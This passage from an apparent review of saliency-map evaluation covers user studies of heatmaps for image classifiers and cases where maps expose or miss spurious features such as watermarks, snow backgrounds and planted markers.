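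The drop with extremal perturbations is the clearest sign in these studies that a learned mask can mislead people. However, users saw the same blurred sum of four masks that Fong and colleagues used for the pointing game. This display is a graded heatmap, so users could not read it as a region sufficient for the label.

A separate analysis estimated how people would do on ordinary photographs. It left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs in the full dataset, where confident and correct labels are by far the most common. It also included the network alone, with a rule that accepted a label if its confidence was above a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, this rule made the right decision for 80.8% of photographs, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the confidence and 88.8% for people with the best heatmap.

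This looks like a real benefit of four points, but it does not appear in the controlled mix. The difference may be partly because heatmaps made people accept more labels, which is usually right when most labels are correct but usually wrong in a mix where most are not. This can't be the only reason, because users of the classifier-independent heatmap rejected labels more often than others and still beat the network alone by about six points or more. Their result is another reason to doubt that the benefit came from learning how ResNet-34 works.

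On ordinary dog photographs, the network alone made the right decision 81.1% of the time. Users shown any heatmap or only the network's confidence did worse, while users shown nearest neighbours reached 82.9%. A person who cannot tell the breeds apart can add little to the classifier's decision, and a heatmap does not teach them how to distinguish the breeds.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether people were more accurate on photographs where the map fitted the object better. They correlated people's accuracy with three localisation scores, including the pointing game, on 150 correctly labelled photographs from each dataset. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22, so the best of the three scores accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For extremal perturbations, and for Grad-CAM on dogs, they were between −0.12 and 0.07. This is strong evidence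 against using localisation scores to predict whether a map will help with a given photograph. Testing whether the scores predict which methods help more would require many more methods than the two tested here.

Eleven researchers in machine learning and computer vision took the ImageNet test. The five with Grad-CAM got 68.0% right, compared with 76.7% for the six with nearest neighbours. The figures are rough because the groups were so small, but there is no sign that experts can get more out of a heatmap than lay users can.

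### Guessing the wrong label

People who understand why a classifier fails should be able to guess its mistakes. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, tested this with 150 crowd workers. They showed each worker a photograph and its true label, said that an algorithm had mislabeled it, and asked which wrong label the algorithm had given. The five options were the algorithm's answer and four classes drawn at random from ImageNet.

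Some workers also saw five maps: extremal perturbations that kept 20%, 40% and 50% of the image, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. In the first experiment, accuracy was 0.81 without maps and 0.73 with them, but the two groups saw different photographs and most workers took part in both. In the stricter second experiment, both groups saw the same 200 photographs and no worker was in more than one group. Accuracy was 0.73 without maps and 0.63 with them.

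Shen and Huang sorted the mistakes by their probable cause:

| Probable cause of the mistake | First experiment, no maps | First experiment, maps | Second experiment, no maps | Second experiment, maps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network used only part of the object | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Network chose another object in view | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Two classes look alike | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
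| Network relied on context | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| "True" label was itself wrong | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

The drop for classes that look alike is fairly easy to explain, because when the wrong options are random, a worker can pick the label that best fits the photograph. This requires no knowledge of neural networks, and five maps with technical descriptions may have distracted workers from doing it.

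Accuracy fell by about 20 points in both experiments on photographs that the network had mislabelled because of context. This drop is more troubling because the maps should have helped people guess the wrong label. For example, the network labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although there was no curtain, and a map that marked the bathroom should have made that label easy to guess. Both drops were statistically significant, but the second experiment included only 18 photographs of this type, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Shen and Huang offer several possible reasons, including that the maps may be least reliable when the classifier fails.

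Because workers saw all the maps together, the experiments don't show how extremal perturbations compare with Grad-CAM. They also don't show that a single map would do harm, because some of the harm may have come from having to reconcile five conflicting maps.

### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin and colleagues reason that if an explanation teaches people a classifier's rule, they should be able to predict the classifier's labels for new photographs once they no longer have the explanation. This ability is also called simulatability.

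Each participant went through three rounds. In each round, they studied five photographs with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, its heatmaps. They then predicted the labels of seven new photographs without heatmaps. If the heatmaps had been visible during the test, participants could have scored perfectly without learning anything, provided the maps encoded the labels.

The measure of success is called utility. After K training photographs, it is

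Utility(K) = (accuracy of people trained with explanations) / (accuracy of people trained without them)

The overall score combines the three rounds, and a score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. On one task, people trained with Grad-CAM averaged 82.5% and people trained without maps averaged 61.6%, for a score of 82.5/61.6 = 1.34.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people and analysed about 240 per task after screening, or roughly 30 per condition. In the first task, participants predicted whether a network would label a photograph "husky" or "wolf". The network's training photographs were biased so that it relied on snow or grass in the background, a set-up borrowed from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The second task used leaves from two plant families that a layperson cannot tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, two classes that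 ResNet-50 often confuses, and half of the photographs were misclassified. In each task, one group saw a placebo, a map of what is visually striking in the photograph regardless of the classifier.

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Placebo map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
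| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Sliding patch (occlusion) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

For huskies and wolves, the gains from Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were statistically significant. This is the best evidence in these experiments that people can learn something true about a classifier from heatmaps. The placebo did not help, so the benefit did not come from seeing an extra picture.

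For leaves, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better than no explanation, but Grad-CAM, with a utility of 1.10, was not. The lower scores for leaves don't mean that the maps helped proportionally less, because the maximum utility differs between tasks. People without maps already predicted 75% of the leaf labels, so perfect predictions would have scored only 1.33, compared with 1.62 for huskies and wolves.

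None of the maps helped with foxes. Grad-CAM had the lowest score, 0.90, but the differences in this task were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that Grad-CAM made performance worse.

Colin and colleagues looked for a property of the maps that would account for these results. Faithfulness, measured by the deletion score, did not account for them, because some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful. Complexity, measured by the size of the map as a compressed image file, did not either. Simpler maps were more useful in one task, but the maps for foxes were no more complex than the others.

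Their preferred explanation is perceptual similarity. They compared the regions that a method marked for each of the two classes and estimated how similar they would look to a person. The more similar the regions were, the less useful the method was. In the husky task, the marked regions show snow for one class and grass for the other, so knowing where to look almost gives the answer. If the maps mark the ears of both kinds of fox, a participant learns that ears matter but still has to work out which difference between the ears decides the label.

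The hypothesis fits the sceptics' distinction between "where" and "what", but three tasks are weak evidence for it. Unlike with the leaves, the classifier was also wrong about the foxes half the time. People may have failed with the foxes because the network's mistakes followed no rule that anyone could learn from fifteen photographs.

*VisionLogic* (2025) tests the idea more directly. It introduces explanations that mark the image regions that switch particular internal features on or off, and it groups examples so that people can recognise what each feature responds to. In the same kind of test with 465 people, the utility was 1.25 for huskies and wolves, 1.10 for otters and beavers, and 0.98 for foxes, where two older concept-based methods scored 0.93 and 0.92.

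These explanations did not help with foxes, but this time people without explanations already predicted about 86% of the fox labels, which left little room for improvement. The result is therefore only weak evidence that missing "what" information is not the sole obstacle. The evidence in Müller's review is more encouraging, because in all six studies that combined maps with concepts, the combination was more useful than maps alone.

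Colin and colleagues did not test a learned mask. The closest method they tested, the sliding patch, does not search for a region, so its results can't substitute for those of a deletion or preservation mask.

### Predicting what happens when part of an image is hidden

Masks should help most when the question is about hiding parts of an image. Shitole and colleagues gave 60 engineering students ten such questions. In each, students saw two versions of a photograph with different parts hidden and chose the one they thought the network would more confidently give its original label. One group had I-GOS, an optimised deletion mask, another had Grad-CAM, and the third had a structured attention graph, the method Shitole and colleagues propose.

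Such a graph starts with up to three different regions, each enough on its own for the network to predict the label. Below each region, it shows the same region with one patch removed and the network's new probability for the label. Lower levels show the results of removing more patches. A reader can see, for instance, that the probability stays high when a bird's head and wing are both visible but drops sharply without the head.

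Students with the graph got 8.6 of the ten questions right on average, compared with 5.4 for those with I-GOS and 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM. Guessing would give an average of 5. Students with the graph were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while students with I-GOS or Grad-CAM were about equally confident in both.

The comparison gave the graph an advantage. The graph lists the network's probabilities for partly hidden versions of the same photograph the students were asked about, and clicking on an answer highlighted the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. Another 20 students who used the graph without the highlighting scored lower, but still significantly better than the groups with I-GOS or Grad-CAM. The extra information in the graph therefore helped, although it came close to giving the answer.

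The example of the two seals, where a deletion mask covers both faces, suggests why I-GOS did poorly. Suppose one answer shows the left face and the other shows half of the right face. The mask marks everything visible in both, so it doesn't show that a whole face is sufficient and half a face may not be. A single map cannot show how regions combine, whether it comes from gradients or from a search. The graph gave students this extra information, but they took longer to answer.

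### When ratings, performance and automatic scores disagree

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, tested whether different ways of evaluating maps would rank the same method first. They compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME in a study of 166 people, nearly all with degrees in information or communication technology. Each participant worked with one method. For each of twelve ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps, estimated what percentage of the class ResNet-50 would label correctly, and predicted whether it would be right about six further photographs.

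| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

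Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than LIME or guided backpropagation, and to significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME. However, guided backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven automatic measures. Whether one method came out ahead, and which one, therefore depended on the type of evidence.

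Grad-CAM's advantage is small and may come from how the maps were displayed. Participants saw Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph, LIME maps over a faint one, and guided backpropagation maps with no photograph underneath. Kares and colleagues put the original photograph above every map to reduce this difference, but participants outside the Grad-CAM group still had to match the two pictures by eye.

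The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the methods helped. ResNet-50 labels roughly three quarters of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. If the test photographs were typical, a person who always predicted "correct" would have been wrong only about 25% of the time. An error rate of 37% is worse than that, though better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

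Kares and colleagues then checked which automatic scores were associated with better estimates of the classifier's accuracy. Classes with better deletion scores had more accurate estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but classes with better insertion scores had less accurate estimates for LIME. The share of the map inside the object's box was the most consistent predictor. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the error was 1.4 points smaller for Grad-CAM and 1.8 points smaller for guided backpropagation. This result is more favourable to localisation than that of Nguyen and colleagues, but it comes from only twelve classes, which differ in many ways besides how well the maps fit.

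Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit safety-critical uses and regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. This recommendation is hard to accept because the method's good scores on a handful of automatic measures do not outweigh its failure in the weight-randomisation check.

### The same map in different tasks

A faithful map can raise performance in one task and lower it in another. For the classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow, a faithful map marks the snow. In the task of Colin and colleagues, people will learn the rule from this map and correctly predict that an empty snowfield gets the label "polar bear". In the task of Nguyen and colleagues, people see a correctly labelled bear, which they can recognise themselves, but they may reject the label because the map marks only the snow. The map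 is faithful in both cases, so neither result would measure its faithfulness.

Müller's review also found that maps helped people with tasks about the classifier mostly when the classifier was wrong, but with tasks about the image only when the classifier was right. In one medical study, maps improved physicians' accuracy when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients, since a highlighted region suggests that there is something to find.

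In an experiment that Müller describes, participants estimated people's ages from photographs of their faces with a network's help. They were equally accurate with normal and deliberately distorted maps, perhaps because they could see the faces and ignored the maps. Task performance is therefore a poor test of whether a map is faithful to the network, especially when people can answer from the photograph alone.

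The tasks are also narrower than the work explanations are meant to support. Most participants were laypeople who spent a few minutes choosing between answers written by a researcher. An engineer inspecting a classifier has no list of possible faults to choose from, although some experiments do ask people to find an unknown shortcut. The engineer can look at hundreds of images and test a suspicion by changing one of them.

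This last difference matters most for learned masks, because their main attraction is that anyone can test them. In these studies, users of extremal perturbations and I-GOS saw only a finished picture, and could not hide a region themselves or see how the score responded. The structured attention graph showed users how the probability changed as patches were removed, and they did far better than users given a single map. An experiment that let people edit the image, starting from a learned mask, would be a fairer test of masks.

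## When a map correctly exposes a spurious feature

Fong and Vedaldi tested one of their own masks that had surprised them by editing the image by hand. The photograph, labeled "chocolate sauce" in ImageNet, shows a jar of sauce and a spoon, and the deletion mask removed the spoon. When they blurred a box over each object in turn, GoogLeNet's probability for "chocolate sauce" fell more for the spoon than for the jar.

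Without that check, a reader could reasonably have dismissed the mask as a failed search, since the same method marked a person in a photograph of a sailing boat. The check shows that the spoon matters more than the jar in this photograph. It does not show that the network ignores the jar, or that the spoon would be enough without the jar, because both edits only removed something. The box over the spoon may also have blurred some of the surrounding sauce.

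Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the network relies on the spoon because ImageNet's chocolate sauce photographs contain more spoons than jars, and the images they looked at seemed to bear this out. This explanation is a conjecture, unlike the fall in the score, which they measured. Counting the spoons and jars would show whether the imbalance exists, but testing whether it caused the reliance would require training a network on photographs without the imbalance.

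### The watermark on the horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tested a copyright watermark in PASCAL VOC more thoroughly. They compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that describes small patches of the image by the directions of their edges, summarises the patches in one long list of numbers and passes the list to a linear classifier.

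Their maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the classifier. At each step, it divides a unit's share of the score among the unit's inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. In the method's basic form, the pixels' shares add up to the class score.

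For horses, the convolutional network's maps marked the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's maps concentrated on the lower left corner, where many of the horse photographs carry a watermark. About a fifth of them have one. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the watermark from a horse photograph and added it to a picture of a sports car, with these results for the Fisher vector classifier:

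| Photograph | With the watermark | Without the watermark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horse | Horse | Not horse |
| Sports car on a meadow | Horse | Not horse |

In these images the watermark decided the answer, and the animal made no difference. Removing the watermark left the convolutional network's output virtually unchanged.

Accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse photographs above others, the Fisher vector classifier scored 80.5% and the network 81.6%. Across all 20 classes, the gap was much wider, with the network at 72.1% and the Fisher vector classifier at 60.0%. Readers could also have misread the map on its own. One might have attributed the bright corner to LRP, whose maps are coarse for this kind of classifier. Another might have concluded that the classifier finds every horse by its watermark, although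 four fifths of the horse photographs have none.

Lapuschkin and colleagues offer two reasons why the network did not rely on the watermark. The Fisher vector classifier divides the image into fixed areas and describes each one separately, so it can easily learn a pattern that always appears in the same corner. The network had also already learned from ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection that includes zebras and sorrel horses. The horse case is therefore good evidence that the dataset was flawed, but not that convolutional networks relied on the watermark.

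### Grouping the maps

People first noticed the watermark by reading individual maps, which is impractical for thousands of images. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the maps automatically and found the watermark again:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink each map, for example to 20 by 20 values.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it, and divide the linked maps into clusters.
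4. Have a person inspect the clusters.

The number of clusters comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the maps form four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. With a few stray links between the groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger.

SpRAy found four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse photographs. One marked the horse and rider, one marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked the watermark, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves produced only one clear group, so the maps contained information about the classifier that the photographs did not.

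SpRAy also exposed a spurious feature in the convolutional network that people had missed when inspecting maps for all 20 classes. The network needs square images, so the software padded oblong photographs by repeating their border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produces plain blue bands, and SpRAy showed that the network used them. A reader who saw only the maps could have concluded that the network relied on the sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues changed the padding but not the real sky, and this strongly affected the network's output.

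Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that in extreme cases a map can reveal this kind of fault from a single test image. One map can raise the suspicion, but it took edits to the horse and car photographs to confirm it, and only a survey of the dataset could show how many images had the watermark.

### Wolves in the snow

Samek and Müller also write that current deep neural networks distinguish wolves from huskies mainly by the snow. The experiment they cite, in *Why Should I Trust You?*, does not support such a general claim. To see whether people would notice a bad classifier, the researchers deliberately trained one on just 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf and no husky had snow in the background. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, which took its inputs from an early layer of the Inception network.

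The researchers confirmed the fault without editing any images, by running the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The LIME map marked a snowy background, so a reader with only the map would conclude that the classifier relied on snow. The test shows that it may instead have responded to brightness near the bottom edge.

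Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course then judged the classifier. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, including two it got wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's maps.

| Students, out of 27 | Before the maps | After the maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
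| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 | 25 |

Nearly half of the students had suspected the background from the classifier's mistakes alone, though all of them had other theories too. The maps made them much more certain. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without maps, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the question again. But the effect is large, and it fits the later finding by Colin and colleagues that heatmaps help people predict the output of a classifier of this kind.

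### Doctors and nurses

A spurious feature can also be part of the person or object that the label names. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 photographs of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other photographs from the search engine, but its test accuracy was only 82%. Grad-CAM maps highlighted people's faces and hair, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

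The map alone would have given little reason for concern. A face is part of a doctor, so the map would count as a hit in the pointing game if annotators had drawn a box around the person. The map also could not show which property of the face mattered, such as gender, glasses or a surgical mask. The evidence for gender came from the pattern of mistakes and the count of men and women.

Selvaraju and colleagues then added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of photographs per class the same, and retrained the network. It reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. This result supports their diagnosis, but the added photographs may also have differed from the original ones in clothing or setting, and the two networks' scores are directly comparable only if both were tested on the same images.

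Gender is also unlikely to have been the network's only evidence. A classifier that labeled every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right for (78 + 93)/2 = 85.5% of the search results, but for only 50% of a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. If the first test set was roughly balanced, a network that scored 82% must have used other features. A more direct test would change only the hairstyle in a photograph and measure the change in the logit for "nurse".

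### How to test a suspicion

None of these cases includes every useful check, but together they suggest a procedure:

1. Collect maps for many images of a class, including images that the classifier gets wrong, and group them by what they mark.
2. State a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, such as "the watermark raises the logit for 'horse'".
3. Remove the feature from images that have it, add it to images of other classes, and move it to a different place. For comparison, make an edit of the same size elsewhere in each image.
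4. Record the logit and the probability before and after each edit.
5. Test the classifier on data in which the feature and the label are unrelated, and report its accuracy separately for each combination of the two.

Removing a feature can fail to show that the classifier uses it when the image contains redundant evidence. If either the bear or the snow is enough for the classifier to predict "polar bear", removing the snow from a photograph of both leaves the score unchanged, which wrongly suggests that the snow does not matter. Adding snow to a picture with neither reveals its effect, because the score rises. The sports car with the watermark is an example of this second test.

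The comparison edit in step 3 controls for the effect of the fill. Blurring any part of a photograph may lower the score a little, so the relevant measure is how much further the score falls when the blur covers the suspected feature. The mammography audit makes the same comparison for lesions. Step 5 needs no edits and measures how many wrong labels the spurious feature causes in practice, which edits cannot measure.

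A deletion mask supplies part of steps 3 and 4, because the search produces an edited image and its class score. If the mask covers the spoon and the score drops sharply, one removal test is already complete. If a preservation mask showed only the watermark and the score for "horse" stayed high, that would be evidence that the watermark was sufficient. A heatmap comes with no edited image, so its reader has to choose a region and a fill, then run the classifier again. The result may be unexpected, as with the truck whose probability rose when a box blurred the bumper that a heatmap had marked.

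The mask's own score is weaker evidence than a new edit, however, because the search chose that exact shape for its effect on the score. A plain box over the spoon is a more independent test. Masks also can't test the effect of replacing or adding a feature, such as giving a nurse a different hairstyle or putting a watermark on a car. A deletion mask over the nurse's hair could show only that blurring the hair lowers the score.

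### Comparing maps across models

Some spurious features are hard to name or edit. For example, a network can often tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray and may use it to predict a disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that looks for this kind of reliance by comparing maps from three networks: the one under examination, one trained to predict the sensitive attribute (such as sex), and a baseline trained for the original task on data balanced for that attribute.

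OSCAR divides each Grad-CAM map into regions and ranks the regions by their average value. It then takes each region's median rank over all test images, which gives one ranking per network. If the examined network relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of the sex classifier more than the baseline can account for. A partial correlation measures this. Let r_TS be the correlation between the examined network and the attribute classifier, and let r_TB and r_SB be their correlations with the baseline:

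ρ = (r_TS − r_TB · r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

Suppose r_TS is 0.8. If both networks also correlate at 0.8 with the baseline, ρ is only 0.44, because much of the resemblance is common to all three. If they correlate at 0.3 with the baseline, ρ is 0.78.

The main tests used networks with a very strong bias. One learned to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, from 10,000 photographs that included only 25 non-blond women and 25 blond men. For ResNet-50, ρ was about 0.96 on these faces and 0.91 for a lung condition in chest X-rays. As the training data became more balanced, ρ fell below zero for the faces and towards zero for the X-rays, so it responds to the bias it is meant to detect. A simpler check, reading gender from the network's internal features, did not respond to the bias. It worked almost as well on the balanced face network as on the biased one,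 so a network can represent an attribute without relying on it for its answers.

The paper also reports significance tests that shuffle the regions, but these tests probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The regions are not independent observations, because ResNet-50's last feature maps have only 49 cells and enlarging them makes neighbouring regions similar.

Achara and colleagues then reduced the weight of the suspect regions inside the network, increased the weight of regions linked to the task, and measured accuracy for the combination of label and attribute on which the network performed worst.

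| Network and dataset | Worst-group accuracy, no change | With OSCAR's weights | With shuffled weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, faces | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, faces | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The first row is strong evidence that the regions matter, because the same weights in the wrong places had no effect on average. The X-ray results are much weaker. Achara and colleagues think that the cues for sex are spread across the chest and that the lung condition has no fixed location, so a map of regions has little to separate.

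OSCAR's single ranking can hide features that matter in only some of the images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) therefore makes the comparison for each image. It produces one map of regions linked to the attribute and another of regions linked to the task, then sorts the pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns. In the ten face photographs most typical of one pattern, 90% of the labels were wrong. Nine of the ten people were men and eight were blond, and blond men were rare in the training data. This is an extreme case, because the paper displays the patterns with the highest error rates, but images flagged as risky based on their patterns also accounted for a disproportionate share of errors on held-out data.

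The 2026 work also hides the marked regions, which is closer to the procedure above. It masks an eighth of each image and measures the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. The gap should shrink if the mask hides the spurious feature. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 with masks based on the recurring patterns. Waterbirds contains images of birds pasted onto land or water, Camelyon17 contains tissue samples from several hospitals, and ISIC2019 contains images of skin lesions from two sources.

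| Dataset | Gap before, in points | Attribute regions hidden | Task regions hidden | Random regions hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA faces | 27.6 | +1.2 | +42.2 | +10.9 |
| Chest X-rays | 41.4 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| Waterbirds | 24.2 | +1.7 | +58.8 | +35.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 39.8 | +9.7 | +14.6 | +1.9 |
| ISIC2019 | 25.0 | +2.2 | +6.7 | +15.2 |

The maps locate evidence for the task well on faces and birds, where hiding that evidence did far more damage than hiding random regions. The case that they locate the spurious feature is weak, because the gap shrank only for X-rays, and random masks shrank it by about as much. One likely reason is redundancy, since hiding an eighth of a Waterbirds photograph leaves most of the lake in view. Achara and colleagues also warn that masked images may differ too much from the training data for the test to be conclusive.

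Adjusting the network's internal features worked better, narrowing ResNet-50's gap by 7.7 points on faces and 5.4 on Waterbirds, but by only 0.1 on X-rays. Training on balanced data, which Selvaraju and colleagues did for their doctor-nurse classifier, reduced the gap much more, from 28 points to 5 on faces and from 24 to 3 on Waterbirds.

Both methods require someone to name the attribute in advance and collect balanced data for it. SpRAy requires neither, so it could reveal a padding pattern that nobody had suspected.

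## When a map hides or wrongly suggests a spurious feature

SpRAy could reveal the padding around the aeroplanes because the padding was in the photographs and always in the same place. A map can miss a spurious feature that is absent from the image or has no particular location. It can also miss one when it shows only one of several regions that would each have been enough for the classifier to assign the label. A map can also wrongly suggest a spurious feature by marking a region that the classifier does not use.

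### A sheep without its patch

In October 2025, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* described an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on photographs of sheep and cows, after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of every sheep photograph. On ordinary photographs, the network often labelled sheep "cow" because the square was missing. For one of these mistakes, the Grad-CAM map marked mainly the sheep.

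A map may correctly mark the evidence in an image and still hide the classifier's reliance on a spurious feature that is absent from it. Suppose a red square adds 4 to the "sheep" logit and a woolly coat adds 1, while any four-legged animal adds 2 to the "cow" logit. A sheep with the square gets 5 for "sheep" and 2 for "cow". Without the square it gets 1 and 2, so the label is "cow". A map for "cow" then correctly marks the animal, which supplies the whole 2, but it doesn't show that the "sheep" logit is 4 lower because the square is missing.

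Deletion and preservation masks can't expose the cause either, because that requires adding something to the image, such as pasting the red square onto the misclassified sheep. Someone would first have to suspect that the square matters.

The paper's method instead looks for the cause in the training images. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights for the test image and for a training image, then measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. If they do, a training step on one image also helps the network classify the other. The method then differentiates this similarity with respect to the training image's pixels, which gives a heatmap over that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps marked the square.

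A separate test on CIFAR-10 supports the method. The researchers kept only the 20% of a training image's pixels with the highest heatmap values, took one training step on the result and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The method needs access to the training data, which outside auditors often lack.

### Rare and moving features

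A spurious feature can also escape notice because most of the images a person inspects do not contain it. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC carry the watermark. Someone who reads the maps for ten random horse photographs has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of seeing no watermarked ones. If only 2% of the photographs had a watermark, the chance would be 82%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) warns for this reason that sensible maps for some images do not show that a network avoids spurious features.

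SpRAy helps by grouping many heatmaps, but it compares them by position. It would probably split a watermark that moves from corner to corner into several clusters, as Hinns and Martens (2025) point out in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*. They instead group the heat by content, using a segmentation model to outline named parts of each image, such as "mane" or "watermark", and averaging the heatmap within each part and then across images. When they put watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs, the average was 0.0135 for the watermark and 0.0051 for the mane, which ranked next.

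This solves the problem of position but not the problem of the unknown feature. In their main demonstration on ImageNet, Hinns and Martens gave the segmentation model twelve parts to look for in each class, starting from ChatGPT's suggestions. If nobody names the watermark and the segmentation model does not pick it out on its own, the table has no row for it.

### The marker and the empty corner

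The 2026 textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* reports heatmaps that point to a spurious feature even when the image does not contain it, which looks like the opposite of the sheep result. It trains two small networks to tell cats from automobiles in CIFAR-10, using 300 images per class. The control network is trained on ordinary images, and the other on images with a white marker of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner of every automobile. The table gives the accuracy of both networks and how often each map's highest point fell inside the marker's 25 pixels.

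| Measure | Control network | Network trained with the marker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, clean images | 86.5% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy, marked images | 83.5% | 98.0% |
| Plain gradient peaks in the corner, marked images | 0% | 96% |
| Grad-CAM peaks in the corner, marked images | 0% | 100% |
| Plain gradient peaks in the corner, clean images | – | 56% |
| Grad-CAM peaks in the corner, clean images | – | 92% |

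The results for marked images are convincing. Both methods nearly always found the marker when the network relied on it. The control network's maps never peaked in the corner, so a bright square alone does not make a map peak there.

The textbook takes the 92% as a sign that Grad-CAM is the more trustworthy detector when the marker is not visible. This is doubtful because the corner of a clean image contains only part of the photograph. If the marker's absence raises the network's score for "cat", a map for "cat" could rightly mark the corner, but a map for "automobile" that marked it would show evidence that is not there. The plain gradient is easier to defend because it only indicates that a small change in the corner would change the score, which is plausible for this network.

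The figure could also come partly from the software. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so if a clean image contains nothing that counts towards the class, the whole map may be zero. NumPy's `argmax` then returns the first position, which is the top left corner. Repeating the experiment with the marker in another corner would rule this out.

There is no figure for the control network on clean images, which would be the natural comparison for the 92%. Even a figure of 0% would show only that training with the marker changed the maps. Editing the corner in clean images, and comparing the effect with that of editing the other three corners, would show whether the corner affects the network's answers.

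A user who didn't know about the marker would see a bright spot over an empty corner, and might investigate or might dismiss the map as poor. The drop in accuracy from 98% to 63% is much clearer evidence, but measuring it also requires knowing about the marker.

### Signals that the user does not know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation systematically, using hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays sorted by the severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

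They then checked whether each network had learned the signal. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes, then counted how many switched to the signal's class. A network counted as "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and as "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every signal and every class. This check is stronger than those in most demonstrations because it establishes, without using any map, that the network relies on the signal.

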